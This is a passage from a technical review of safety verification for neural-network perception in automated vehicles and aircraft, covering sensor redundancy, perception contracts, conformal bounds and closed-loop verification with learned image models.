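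The alternative is to look for shared causes and model them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a system that lets the driver look away in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It starts with a simplified example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the misses are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers who recorded only whether the car stopped would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

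Werling and colleagues then drop the assumption of independence. Engineers list what could affect each sensor, such as rain or the angle of the other vehicle, and test these conditions on a track. They keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects several subsystems, and simulate all the influences together. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so treating the two effects separately could understate the risk. This method needs far less data than a statistical proof of independence, but it covers only the causes the engineers listed.

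### Mobileye's two systems

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes the company's current approach, which began with two development cars, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. The production system combines the two, with cameras as the main part. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains the reason for keeping the two models separate. If software merges all the sensors into one model and relies on all of them, mud on the camera lens can spoil the whole model, even though the radar and lidar still work.

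Mobileye says that this design reduces the validation data from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The company's safety methodology multiplies the two systems' chances of missing an important object to get the overall chance of missing it. This assumes that the systems' misses are exactly independent, a stronger assumption than the 2017 paper made. In Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, chief executive Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works for software bugs, but a shared cause could still make both phones fail together, such as a tunnel that blocks both signals.

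The car also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. The table assumes three independent sensors, each of which misses a danger once in 30,000 hours and reports a false one just as often.

| The car brakes when | It misses a danger | It brakes for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor asks for it | Once in 27 trillion hours | Once in 10,000 hours |
| At least two ask for it | Once in 300 million hours | Once in 300 million hours |
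| All three ask for it | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 27 trillion hours |

Braking whenever any sensor detects an obstacle misses the fewest obstacles, but a fleet of a thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, would brake unnecessarily about once a day. Braking only when most of the sensors detect an obstacle keeps both missed obstacles and unnecessary braking rare.

Voting doesn't work when there are more than two possible answers, because three systems may give three different positions for the lane. For these cases, Mobileye uses a design called primary-guardian-fallback. The guardian system checks whether the primary system's answer is valid. If it is, the car uses it, and otherwise the car uses the fallback system's answer.

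The result can be wrong in three ways:

1. The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
2. The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
3. The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two failures, so if every system fails independently with probability ε, the total probability of failure is about 3ε², as with a majority vote. Mobileye notes that the two methods are the same for a yes-or-no decision. If the camera and radar disagree about braking, the lidar must agree with one of them, so it decides the outcome.

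Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue against training one network on all the sensors together. In their mathematical example, two sensors are easy to learn from and the third, which represents the camera, is hard. A network trained on all three soon learns the easy two, and then makes too few mistakes to learn much from the third. Its error stays near ε for a long time, while separately trained systems with a majority vote easily reach about ε². Because the example assumes independent errors, it shows that joint training can fail to use redundancy, but not how much redundancy real sensors offer.

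Mobileye does not expect redundancy to handle every failure. *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (Driving Vision News, 2025) reports that Shashua separated rare, unpredictable errors from ones that engineers can reproduce on a test track, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road. Redundancy is for the rare errors, while the methods of ISO 21448 are meant to remove the reproducible ones. This partly answers the objection about shared causes, because engineers can often reproduce errors with a shared cause, though they have to find them first.

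Mobileye has also changed its overall target. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets a target of an average time between failures at least as long as that of human drivers, along with eliminating unreasonable risk. This target is much easier to support than 10⁻⁹. In the earlier example, two subsystems could share 1% of their failures and still meet the human benchmark.

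### Recordings of human driving

The 10⁵ hours are recordings of human driving, but the perception system will work in a car that drives differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose human recordings because testing with the car's own driving would require new road tests after each change, which they considered impractical. They expected the difference to be minor once engineers had artificially varied the data.

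Small differences between recorded and actual driving can still matter when failures are concentrated in rare situations. Suppose half of a subsystem's failures happen in tight merges, which take up 0.1% of the recorded hours, but the self-driving car spends 1% of its time in them. The subsystem's failure rate would then be 5.5 times what the recordings suggest. If this is true of both subsystems, multiplying their rates gives about 30 times as many joint failures. Engineers could detect such a shift from the car's own test drives in far fewer hours than a full validation would take, because they would only need to compare how often each situation occurs.

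### The case for cameras alone

A camera-only car would avoid the cost of other sensors and the problem of choosing which sensor to trust when they disagree. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list low price, high resolution and texture as the advantages of cameras. One image can show other vehicles, lane markings, traffic lights and even what a pedestrian seems about to do. People also drive mainly by sight.

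The main weakness of cameras is judging distance, because an image is flat. A detailed map helps, since software that knows the shape of the road can calculate how far away a vehicle standing on it is. Overlapping cameras can also triangulate distance. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* describes a Mobileye car that drove with twelve cameras and no radar or lidar, so the approach can at least work in ordinary driving.

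If most remaining failures involve rare objects that no network recognises, a second set of sensors adds little. With 60% of failures shared, a second set would reduce failures from one in 30,000 hours to one in 50,000, and halving the camera system's failure rate would do more. A company with many customers could also test its cars against the human benchmark directly, without assuming that sensors fail independently. A million cars driving 300 hours a year would record 300 million hours, and three million hours without a fatal crash would be enough to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour. However, if drivers are supervising, they will prevent some of the crashes that the test is supposed to count.

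Low sun and bad weather are harder to dismiss as problems for cameras. Mobileye considers camera-only systems cheaper but harder to bring to a high mean time between failures (MTBF). It has a commercial interest in this view, but it sells both camera-only systems for driver assistance and systems that add radar and lidar for driverless cars. Its planned robotaxi service uses independent sensing systems in parallel, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

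This division is sensible. In a driver-assistance car, the driver can catch some of what the cameras miss, though low sun may blind both. A driverless car with only cameras has no such backup. Adding a radar-lidar system would help even if it shared 10% of the cameras' failures, because it would catch the other 90%.

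## What is a perception contract, and what has been proved with one?

Independent sensors can make perception errors rarer, but a developer also needs to know how large an error the safety rules can tolerate. For most components, a specification sets the limit. Brakes might have to deliver at least 4 metres per second squared within half a second, which an engineer can test. Nobody can write a similar specification for "sees a car correctly", because the input is an image made of millions of numbers, and no list of conditions on those numbers separates every image that contains a car from every image that doesn't. The car might be white against snow, for example, or half hidden by a van.

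Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues make the same point about lanes in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), since lanes are hard to define by the brightness of pixels. The requirement for a lane-keeping system is easy to state, because the car just has to stay between the lines. They therefore work back from the requirement for the whole car to what perception must deliver. Their group, led by Sayan Mitra at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, later called the result a perception contract.

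### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract is a map M that gives, for each true state x, the set of outputs that perception may produce in that state. It comes with an invariant set R, which contains only safe states, and a list of environments, such as levels of fog and light. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

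1. Conformance: in every state x in R and every listed environment, the real perception system's output is in M(x).
2. Correctness: from every state x in R, if the controller receives any output in M(x), the next state is also in R.

If both conditions hold and the car starts in R, it never leaves R, by the same kind of induction as in the RSS proof.

As in the traffic-light example at the start, only conformance involves the neural network, while correctness concerns the controller and the car's physics. Unlike in that example, perception has to stay within a range rather than be exactly right.

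M is hard to choose. It must allow enough error for a real network to conform, since no real network always outputs the exact truth, but not so much that the controller can no longer be proved safe. If M allowed any output, every network would conform, but no controller could keep the car safe.

### A 5% error and a 20% error

In the running example, two cars travel at 25 metres per second and the safe distance is 61.6 metres. Suppose the reported speeds are exact, but perception may overestimate the gap by up to 5%. If the true gap is d, M(d) contains every value up to 1.05d. The contract doesn't need to limit underestimates here, because they only make the car brake early.

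A controller that starts the proper response at a perceived 61.6 metres would fail the correctness condition, because the true gap could be as little as 58.7 metres. If it responds at a perceived 64.7 metres (61.6 × 1.05), the true gap is at least 61.6 metres and the RSS proof applies.

If fog raises the possible error to 20% and the car still responds at 64.7 metres, the true gap could be as small as 53.9 metres (64.7 ÷ 1.2), so the proof no longer applies. The table shows the worst case for three sizes of error, with the front car braking hard at the moment the perceived gap reaches 64.7 metres.

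| Largest overestimate | True gap at that moment | Speed at impact | Threshold that would restore the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.6 m | No collision | 64.7 m |
| 10% | 58.8 m | 17 km/h | 67.8 m |
| 20% | 53.9 m | 28 km/h | 73.9 m |

Using the 73.9-metre threshold in all weather would reduce a lane's capacity from about 1,300 cars per hour to about 1,150. A developer could switch thresholds in fog instead, but then the car would have to recognise fog, which is another perception task. The remaining option is to exclude heavy fog from the operational design domain.

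A missed car breaks the contract at any threshold, because reporting an empty road amounts to an unlimited overestimate of the gap. So a contract for following distance must also forbid misses, at least at distances where the self-driving car might need to brake. The contracts in the studies below cover a few numbers, such as the distance to one vehicle or the car's position in its lane, rather than a full list of road users.

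### Building a contract for lane keeping

Hsieh and colleagues built a contract for a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings in camera images. The network's output gives the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. They constructed M in five steps:

1. They chose an invariant that the controller preserves when perception is perfect. It combines the distance and angle errors into one number, which must not grow from one moment to the next.
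2. They divided the car's possible positions and angles into cells and collected at least 300 simulated images in each. A linear regression then estimated what LaneNet typically reports for each true position. This gives the centre of M, which allows for any consistent bias in the network.
3. An optimiser searched for the report closest to that centre that would make the controller violate the invariant. The distance to it, minus a small allowance for numerical error, is the tolerable error.
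4. They replaced the network with M in the car's control code, and a program-checking tool called CBMC verified that the invariant holds for every report M allows.
5. They ran the real network on test images and counted how often its reports fell inside M.

With the finest division, into 160 cells, more than 90% of the reports in several cells fell inside M. Matches improved with finer cells and when testing used only two-lane roads instead of a mix of two, four and six lanes. A second study, of a farm robot driving between rows of crops, showed the same pattern.

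The match was very poor in one band of cells, including those where the car is centred and pointing straight ahead. The combined error there is already close to zero, so almost any mistake by the network increases it, and the tolerable error shrinks to nothing. Hsieh and colleagues regard this as a minor problem because a centred car is in no danger, but the induction must also hold in those cells, where a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time. A weaker invariant, such as staying within 30 centimetres of the centre, would suit those cells better.

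*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents another way to generate contracts automatically, and reports that the contracts generalised well to images recorded while the systems were running.

### Finding the conditions in which a landing is safe

A contract that covers every kind of weather may allow perception errors too large for any controller to handle. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that narrows the conditions until a proof succeeds. The paper applies it to a prototype system that lands an aircraft using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and geometry turns these into the aircraft's position. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres out and 120 metres up, and the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on the way down.

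The experiments varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The algorithm fits a contract to sampled images, then uses reachability analysis to compute every position the aircraft could reach if the perception outputs stay within the contract. If some of those positions are outside the boxes, it splits the starting positions into smaller groups, discards the lighting conditions that cause the largest errors, and fits a new contract. It stops when every possible path stays inside the boxes, or when it finds a case where the aircraft must leave them.

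For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a proof after 12 rounds, with a contract that covered 92.4% of the sampled outputs. All 30 test landings in the remaining conditions stayed within the boxes, while eight of ten in the discarded conditions failed. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from there failed.

Landing was unreliable in fairly normal ambient light when the sun was at certain angles, because glare washed out the runway, but it was reliable at the same angles in dimmer ambient light. An engineer who tested each factor separately would probably have missed this, so the method is useful for defining an operational design domain even without the proof.

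The same paper applied the method to a racing drone flying through gates in a simulator made from photographs of a real laboratory. The drone's contract covered only 72.4% of sampled outputs. All 20 test flights in the accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of the 20 outside them failed. The successful flights are good evidence that the drone usually succeeds in the accepted conditions, but they do not confirm the proof, because it requires every output to be inside the contract and 6.4% of outputs on those flights were outside. In one of the successful aircraft landings, the aircraft also left the region that the reachability analysis had calculated it would stay within.

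Li, Ji and colleagues extended the idea in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025), where the contract must ensure that the system stays safe and also converges on its target. They tested it on the landing system with rendered images and images from Google Earth. According to Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, engineers are using the group's approach to help land drones on aircraft carriers, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft.

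### Drones in fog

Formation flight provides a close parallel to the 20% example. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2022) studies drones that keep their positions by comparing images of the ground from neighbouring cameras. The controller rounds each distance to a scale on which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the perceived and true distances round to the same value, the error does not change what the drone does.

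The contract requires exactly this, so it allows the perceived distance to differ from the true one by a factor of up to √a. Setting a = 1.1 allows an error of about 5% either way, and a = 1.44 allows about 20%. The tolerance is a proportion because the errors grow with distance.

To choose a, the researchers sampled 10,000 relative positions between 2 and 20 metres in a simulator and set bounds that covered 99% or 90% of the results. Errors increased sharply beyond about 15 metres because the two images no longer overlapped enough. The researchers repeated the process at five levels of fog, and the value of a needed to cover the data rose faster than exponentially as the fog thickened.

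Their safety theorem guarantees that the drones never come too close or drift too far apart if the rounding is fine enough and the drones start from suitable positions. In heavy fog, a becomes so large that no starting position qualifies, so the theorem is still true but doesn't cover any actual flight. It also assumes that the drones are perfectly synchronised and share images without delay, although Hsieh and colleagues suggest including a fixed delay as part of the perception error.

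### Working backwards from what perception reports

M gives the possible reports for a known true state. On the road the situation is reversed, because the car has the report and needs to know the true state. An inverse perception contract gives, for each report y, every true state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

If the gap estimate can be wrong by up to 5% in either direction, an estimate of 64.7 metres means the true gap is between 61.6 and 68.1 metres. The car can apply its rule to the worst value in that range. PURSS uses a range in a similar way, but takes it from the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. An inverse contract takes it from recorded differences between the network's estimates and the truth, so it can detect a network that is consistently overconfident.

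Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested a perception contract on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high. They recorded 5,000 pairs of estimated and true pad positions, then trained a small neural network to draw an ellipsoid around each estimate. The training penalised the network for leaving out the true position and for making the ellipsoid large. Without the size penalty, the network could have succeeded by always drawing an enormous ellipsoid.

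The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside the box; otherwise, it moved closer and measured again. It landed correctly in all ten trials. A version that treated its first estimate as nearly exact landed correctly in one of ten.

The errors came mainly from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's position. The ellipsoid missed the true position 0.19% of the time with the delay used in training and 11.05% of the time at the longest delay tested. The tests used only about 300 measurements per setting, so the lowest figure is rough, but the trend is clear. An unnoticed change in software timing was enough to invalidate the contract, although the camera, pad and room stayed the same.

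### Correcting cruise control while driving

Miao and colleagues applied the idea to a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The car kept its lane and followed another vehicle, using the networks YOLO to detect the vehicle and LaneNet to find the lane. In emergencies, it braked according to the RSS formula, so the study tested an RSS rule with learned perception as its input.

A Bayesian neural network was trained on 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, collected over three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather settings. The network gives a slightly different answer each time it runs, so running it repeatedly on one perception output produces a set of possible true states. The software then picks the riskiest state in the set, such as the one with the shortest gap, and the controller acts as if it were the true state.

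The tests covered three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods, making 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather and either left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. With the correction, it safely completed 33 of those 45. In those 33, it took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, which suggests that the correction seldom made it slow down unnecessarily.

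Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 failures and found that in each one the true state was at some point outside the set that the inverse contract gave. The controller then prepared for the worst state in the set while the car was in a state outside it. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were spread evenly and the car checked ten times a second, there would be nearly one miss every second, so many must have been harmless.

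Their results also show that the failures depended on how the car steered.

| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios without correction | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which aims at a point further along the lane | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley, which corrects the angle and distance from the lane centre | 15 | 12 |
| A simpler geometric method | 15 | 15 |

The networks, roads and weather were the same in each row. The results probably differed because the steering methods took the car to different positions, and the inverse contract was less accurate in some of them. Conformance therefore depends on the controller as well as on perception, so a developer who changes the controller may need to test perception again, even if the network hasn't changed.

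The method also needs a way to rank states by risk, so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This works well for the gap ahead, because braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a long one. Steering is less suited to such a ranking. A car half a metre left of the lane centre and one half a metre right of it are equally at risk, but they need to steer in opposite directions. If the set includes both positions, steering to correct one could be wrong for the other.

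### Conformance is tested, not proved

The main objection to perception contracts is that the proof covers only the correctness condition, while conformance is only checked on samples. Every theorem above assumes that perception always satisfies the contract, but in each case perception violated it on some of the data. Miao and colleagues say that any method that learns the inverse contract from data will have this problem.

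A second weakness is the choice of environments. Conformance applies only to the conditions on the developer's list, and Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the ones that matter. The landing study varied two conditions. Ten levels of each make 100 combinations to sample, but ten levels of ten conditions would make ten billion, and the glare result shows that combinations matter. A trailer with an open road painted on its back would be on the list only if somebody thought of it.

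Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the share of outputs inside the contract as the probability that the car is safe. They sampled positions and conditions evenly, whereas a real car might spend nearly all its time in a few of them, so its actual share could be higher or lower. In the landing study, 98.6% of outputs fell inside the contract during simulated landings, compared with 92.4% in the original sample. A car that often drives into low sun could do much worse than the evenly sampled average.

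Contracts are still useful despite these serious objections. With a contract, a test engineer who finds a 12% error in a distance estimate can use the controller and the safe distance to work out whether the error matters, which would otherwise be impossible. Developers can also use a contract to identify which conditions to exclude, and to distinguish failures where perception broke the contract from failures where the controller was unsafe even though perception met it. Without a contract, these failures would look alike in a crash report.

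Păsăreanu and colleagues' taxiing study instead leaves the actual network out of its analysis, so its result stays valid when the network changes. Other studies model perception errors as probabilities rather than fixed limits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds such a model from sample runs, then checks whether it holds where the system will operate.

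### What statistical bounds can add

Statistics can at least put a limit on how misleading a sample is. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If a share p̂ of n independent samples falls inside the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For the landing system, the goal was to estimate the share of outputs that conform to the contract to within one percentage point, with 99.9% confidence. This requires about 34,500 samples, and the test used 40,000. The measured share was 92.4%, which supports a claim that at least 91.4% of outputs conform.

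Sun and colleagues prove a similar bound for their learned ellipsoids, but it gets weaker as the network gets larger relative to the data. Their network has more than 10,000 parameters, and they had 5,000 samples. One term in the bound is then at least 17 times the ratio between the result's sensitivity to the parameters and a setting used in training. Unless that ratio is below about 0.06, the bound on the error rate is above 100% and gives no information. The test flights are better evidence for the ellipsoids than this bound.

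Conformal prediction avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of the network. To apply it to the gap ahead:

1. Collect 999 examples that played no part in training, and divide the perceived gap by the true gap in each.
2. Sort the 999 ratios from smallest to largest.
3. For 95% coverage, take the 950th, which is the sample size plus one, multiplied by 0.95.

If the 950th of the 999 ratios is 1.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the next overestimate will be at most 5%. The result holds for any network and any pattern of errors, and the car can use it directly as an inverse contract. For 99.9% coverage, the developer would have to use the largest ratio. Covering all but one case in a million would require about a million examples.

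The guarantee assumes that the next case is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. Driving breaks this assumption, partly because consecutive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so 999 frames from a few drives provide much less evidence than 999 independent examples. The 95% is also an average over all conditions, so coverage can be much lower in fog, as with the calibration check discussed earlier. Developers can use foggy examples to set a separate margin for fog, as long as they have enough of them and the car recognises the fog.

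Coverage of 95% for each check is also far too low for a whole drive. At ten checks a second, the true gap would fall outside the range about once every two seconds. A developer could instead record the worst overestimate in each of 999 complete drives and set the margin at the 950th smallest. The margin would then hold throughout 95% of drives, but it would be much wider because it would be based on the worst moment of each drive.

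Whole drives still have to resemble the ones in the sample. A new planner, a different city or a longer camera delay can change the errors, as the quadcopter and cruise-control tests showed. Software can check for such changes afterwards, because once a car has driven up to an object, it can work out much more accurately how far away the object was a few seconds earlier. But by then the car has already driven with the wrong margin, and the check cannot reveal an object that no sensor detected.

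## Can the whole loop, neural network included, be verified?

So far, researchers have verified the whole loop only for small systems, and only with a substitute for the camera. A perception contract leaves the network itself to be checked by testing. To verify the whole loop, the proof must also cover the network and the images it receives.

### What a complete proof would need

One equation describes a single time step of the closed loop:

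s_next = f(s, C(P(s, e)))

Here s is the true state, such as the gap and the speed, and e stands for conditions such as light and weather. The camera P turns both into an image, the software C turns the image into a braking command, and f gives the car's resulting motion.

A complete proof needs a model of every part of the loop. Engineers have good equations for the car's motion, and the network, though large, is an exactly specified calculation. The camera is the hardest part to model, because an image depends on paint, shadows, reflections, rain on the lens and everything else in view, and no equation covers all of these. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, call modelling the environment the main obstacle.

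Once researchers have a model of the camera, verification usually works like this:

1. Divide the starting states into small cells, for example all gaps from 30 to 30.6 metres combined with all speeds from 15 to 15.3 metres per second.
2. Calculate the range of values that each pixel could take for any state in the cell.
3. Pass these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to get a range of braking commands.
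4. Use the equations of motion to get a range of next states, and repeat until the car has stopped.
5. If none of the possible states is a collision, every start in the cell is safe. Otherwise, the cell may be unsafe or the ranges may be too wide, so divide the cell and try again.

The ranges widen because the calculation doesn't account for how quantities change together. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Thousands of pixels change together as a car approaches an obstacle, so this error builds up in every layer and at every time step.

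### Calculating the image from geometry

If a scene is simple enough, a verifier can model the camera with geometry. In the basic camera model, an object W metres wide and Z metres away appears F × W ÷ Z pixels wide, where F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 1,000, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 40 pixels wide at 45 metres. If the distance could be anything from 44 to 46 metres, the car's apparent width is between 39.1 and 40.9 pixels. The verifier can turn ranges like these into a range of values for each pixel and pass those through the network.

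NNLander-VeriF, a 2022 framework by Santa Cruz and Shoukry for aircraft that land by camera, uses a geometric model. Geng, Li and colleagues judge in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) that such models work well for runways and lane keeping but struggle in less structured places. A runway has a known shape and a few straight edges, whereas a model of a street would have to describe the geometry of every pedestrian, parked car and puddle. Even then, the proof would cover only an idealised version of the street.

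### A generative network that stands in for the camera

Another option is to train a network to produce the images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of one network that draws images and another that tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Katz and colleagues used one in 2022 to study an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. As Akinwande and colleagues describe it, the method had four steps:

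1. Collect images from the flight simulator X-Plane, each labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading.
2. Train a GAN to draw the image for any given position and heading. It also takes two random numbers, which account for differences between images taken from the same place.
3. Train a smaller network to imitate the GAN, because the original was too hard to verify.
4. Connect the smaller network to the perception network and the steering rule, and check the combined system with standard verification tools.

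The property required the aircraft to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The starting positions and headings formed a 128 by 128 grid. Each image was only 8 by 16 pixels, but the smaller network still had 232,000 parameters.

Cai and colleagues applied the approach to emergency braking in 2025. A car in the CARLA driving simulator approaches a stationary obstacle, and a network uses 32-by-32-pixel images to estimate the distance to it. A second network uses this estimate and the car's true speed to choose how hard to brake, 20 times a second. The grid has 10,000 cells, covering distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. With a GAN generating grayscale images, their method took 374 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours) and left 38% of the cells undecided.

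The random numbers are a weakness of this approach because they have no physical meaning. Even if a proof covers every value from −0.8 to 0.8, an engineer can't tell which weather or light conditions it includes.

### World models with and without changing light

Akinwande and colleagues trained a world model, a network that learns to predict what an environment looks like. They replaced the GAN's random numbers with a physical quantity, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 240 simulated approaches in one CARLA town and trained a network of about 29,000 parameters, in about 30 seconds, to reproduce the colour images from the car's state and the sun's height. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.82 against recordings not used in training, compared with 0.49 for a GAN with 3.9 million parameters.

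They also improved the verifier. It first simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it calculates the reachable states forwards from the start, as in the steps above. Where the ranges become too wide, it also works backwards from the collision to show that no state the car could have reached by that point leads to a crash.

The table shows the results for the 10,000 cells.

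| Stand-in for the camera | Verifier | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the verifier had not yet reached. Checking them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, or five months on a single GPU.

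Nearly a third of the starting states lead to a collision even under full braking, because the paper's equations of motion limit the simulated car's braking to 7.9 metres per second squared. Another group, about 39%, is safe whatever the network reports, because the car slows at 2.5 metres per second squared even with the brakes off. Perception affects the outcome only in the remaining 30% or so. The controller therefore avoids most of the avoidable crashes, but the proof tests perception in far fewer cells than the totals suggest.

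A more accurate network was harder to verify. The colour result uses a small perception network with an average error of 38 centimetres. The original network, with 1.7 million parameters, had an error of 17 centimetres. In 10 GPU-hours, the verifier could prove only 10 cells safe with the original network, compared with 120 with the small one. A developer might therefore have to accept less accurate perception to get a safety proof.

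Geng and colleagues leave out variation by using a world model that draws exactly one image of 96 by 96 pixels for each state. They argue that a GAN's random numbers make a verifier consider far more images than a camera would produce. In their CARLA braking test, the calculated range for the car's safety margin was 1.83 metres wide with a GAN and 0.48 metres with their model. The drawback is that the proof covers only one set of conditions, so it would not show what happens when the sun is low.

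Another drawback of their training method is that the image model depends partly on the controller it is supposed to test. The method rewards the model for generating images that make the controller act as it would on a real image, and gives more weight to the pixels that affect the controller most. This keeps the simulated car's path realistic, but when the researchers weighted the reward heavily, the images got much worse while the controller's actions hardly changed. An updated controller might respond to different pixels, so the developer would probably have to retrain the image model as well.

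The braking test covered two seconds and started with the car travelling at about 6 metres per second, 6 to 8 metres from a stopped vehicle. The car had to stop without hitting the vehicle and end up no more than 3.5 metres from it. Brake strength could also vary, which made four quantities in all. After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, the best method had decided about 44% of the starting states. On CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, it decided 92%.

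Tighter range calculations take the verifier much longer. On the braking system, the quickest method took 0.13 seconds for each group of starting states and gave a safety margin with a range nearly 2 metres wide. The tightest method narrowed the range to 0.2 metres but took 149 seconds. The image and the network caused about 78% of the excess width on average, and the car's motion caused the rest.

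### Rendering a real place

Neural rendering could make the stand-in look much more like a real road. A neural radiance field is a network that learns the colour and density of each point in a place from photographs, so software can draw the place from new viewpoints. Gaussian splatting does the same with many soft coloured blobs. The racing-drone simulator in the previous section was also built from photographs.

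Even if the rendered images are realistic, a proof also requires a guarantee that they include everything the camera could record. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes this as an open question. For example, images rendered from photographs taken on a dry afternoon don't show the same junction in sleet or with a lorry parked on the corner.

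### Using measured error rates instead of images

Some researchers model only how often perception is wrong, not the images themselves. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for emergency braking in CARLA. The neural network YOLO11 reports whether there is an obstacle ahead. If it reports one, the car brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on its speed and its distance from the obstacle. If it reports nothing, the car does not brake.

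The method has four steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, and measure how often the network detects the obstacle in each.
2. Replace each measured rate with a range that allows for the limited amount of data. For example, 150 detections in 200 frames give a rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 81%.
3. Widen the range again, because the rate also changes within a bin. A fitted curve gives an estimate of how much. In a test with made-up detection rates, the rate fell from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres, so the average for a ten-metre bin would be wrong at both ends.
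4. Combine these ranges with a model of the car, and use a model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of events in a model. The one here, PRISM, calculates the lowest and highest probability that the car stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

Cleaveland and colleagues measured the detection rates from 181,000 frames recorded while the car approached a red Toyota Prius at 6 metres per second. They then ran the complete system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The range their method calculated contained the true probability for every bin width they tried, whereas the range from an earlier method that used the measured rates directly never did.

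A method that correctly predicts a 66% crash rate is useful because the developer would have known not to release the system. But the theorem assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection rate varies within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say this assumption largely held in their tests, and they leave the theory to future work.

The model also represents real driving poorly because it makes a fresh random draw at each step, with odds that depend only on the distance. If the network detects an obstacle 90% of the time, the chance of ten misses in a row in the model is one in ten billion. But real misses tend to persist, as discussed earlier, and in the worst case the chance would be close to one in ten. This mattered less in the simulator, which used a single familiar car, than it would on a road.

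### Checking the stand-in against reality

All of these proofs are about the stand-in. A proof that a car with a GAN for a camera never hits the obstacle applies to a real car only to the extent that the GAN's images match what the real camera would record. Geng and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues both state that their guarantees cover only the substitute system, and both measured the images' accuracy against CARLA, a simulator that itself only approximates a real road. Like conformance to a perception contract, the accuracy of a stand-in has to be tested.

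*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* makes this test part of the guarantee. It starts much like the braking study, with ranges of probabilities for perception's errors in each small region of the state space, and uses a model checker to find the lowest probability that the system reaches its goal safely. It then adds a third step, for a new environment:

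1. Collect new data there, with the true states known.
2. In each region, calculate how likely it is that the true error rates in the new environment fall inside the model's ranges.
3. Combine the results for all regions into one figure.

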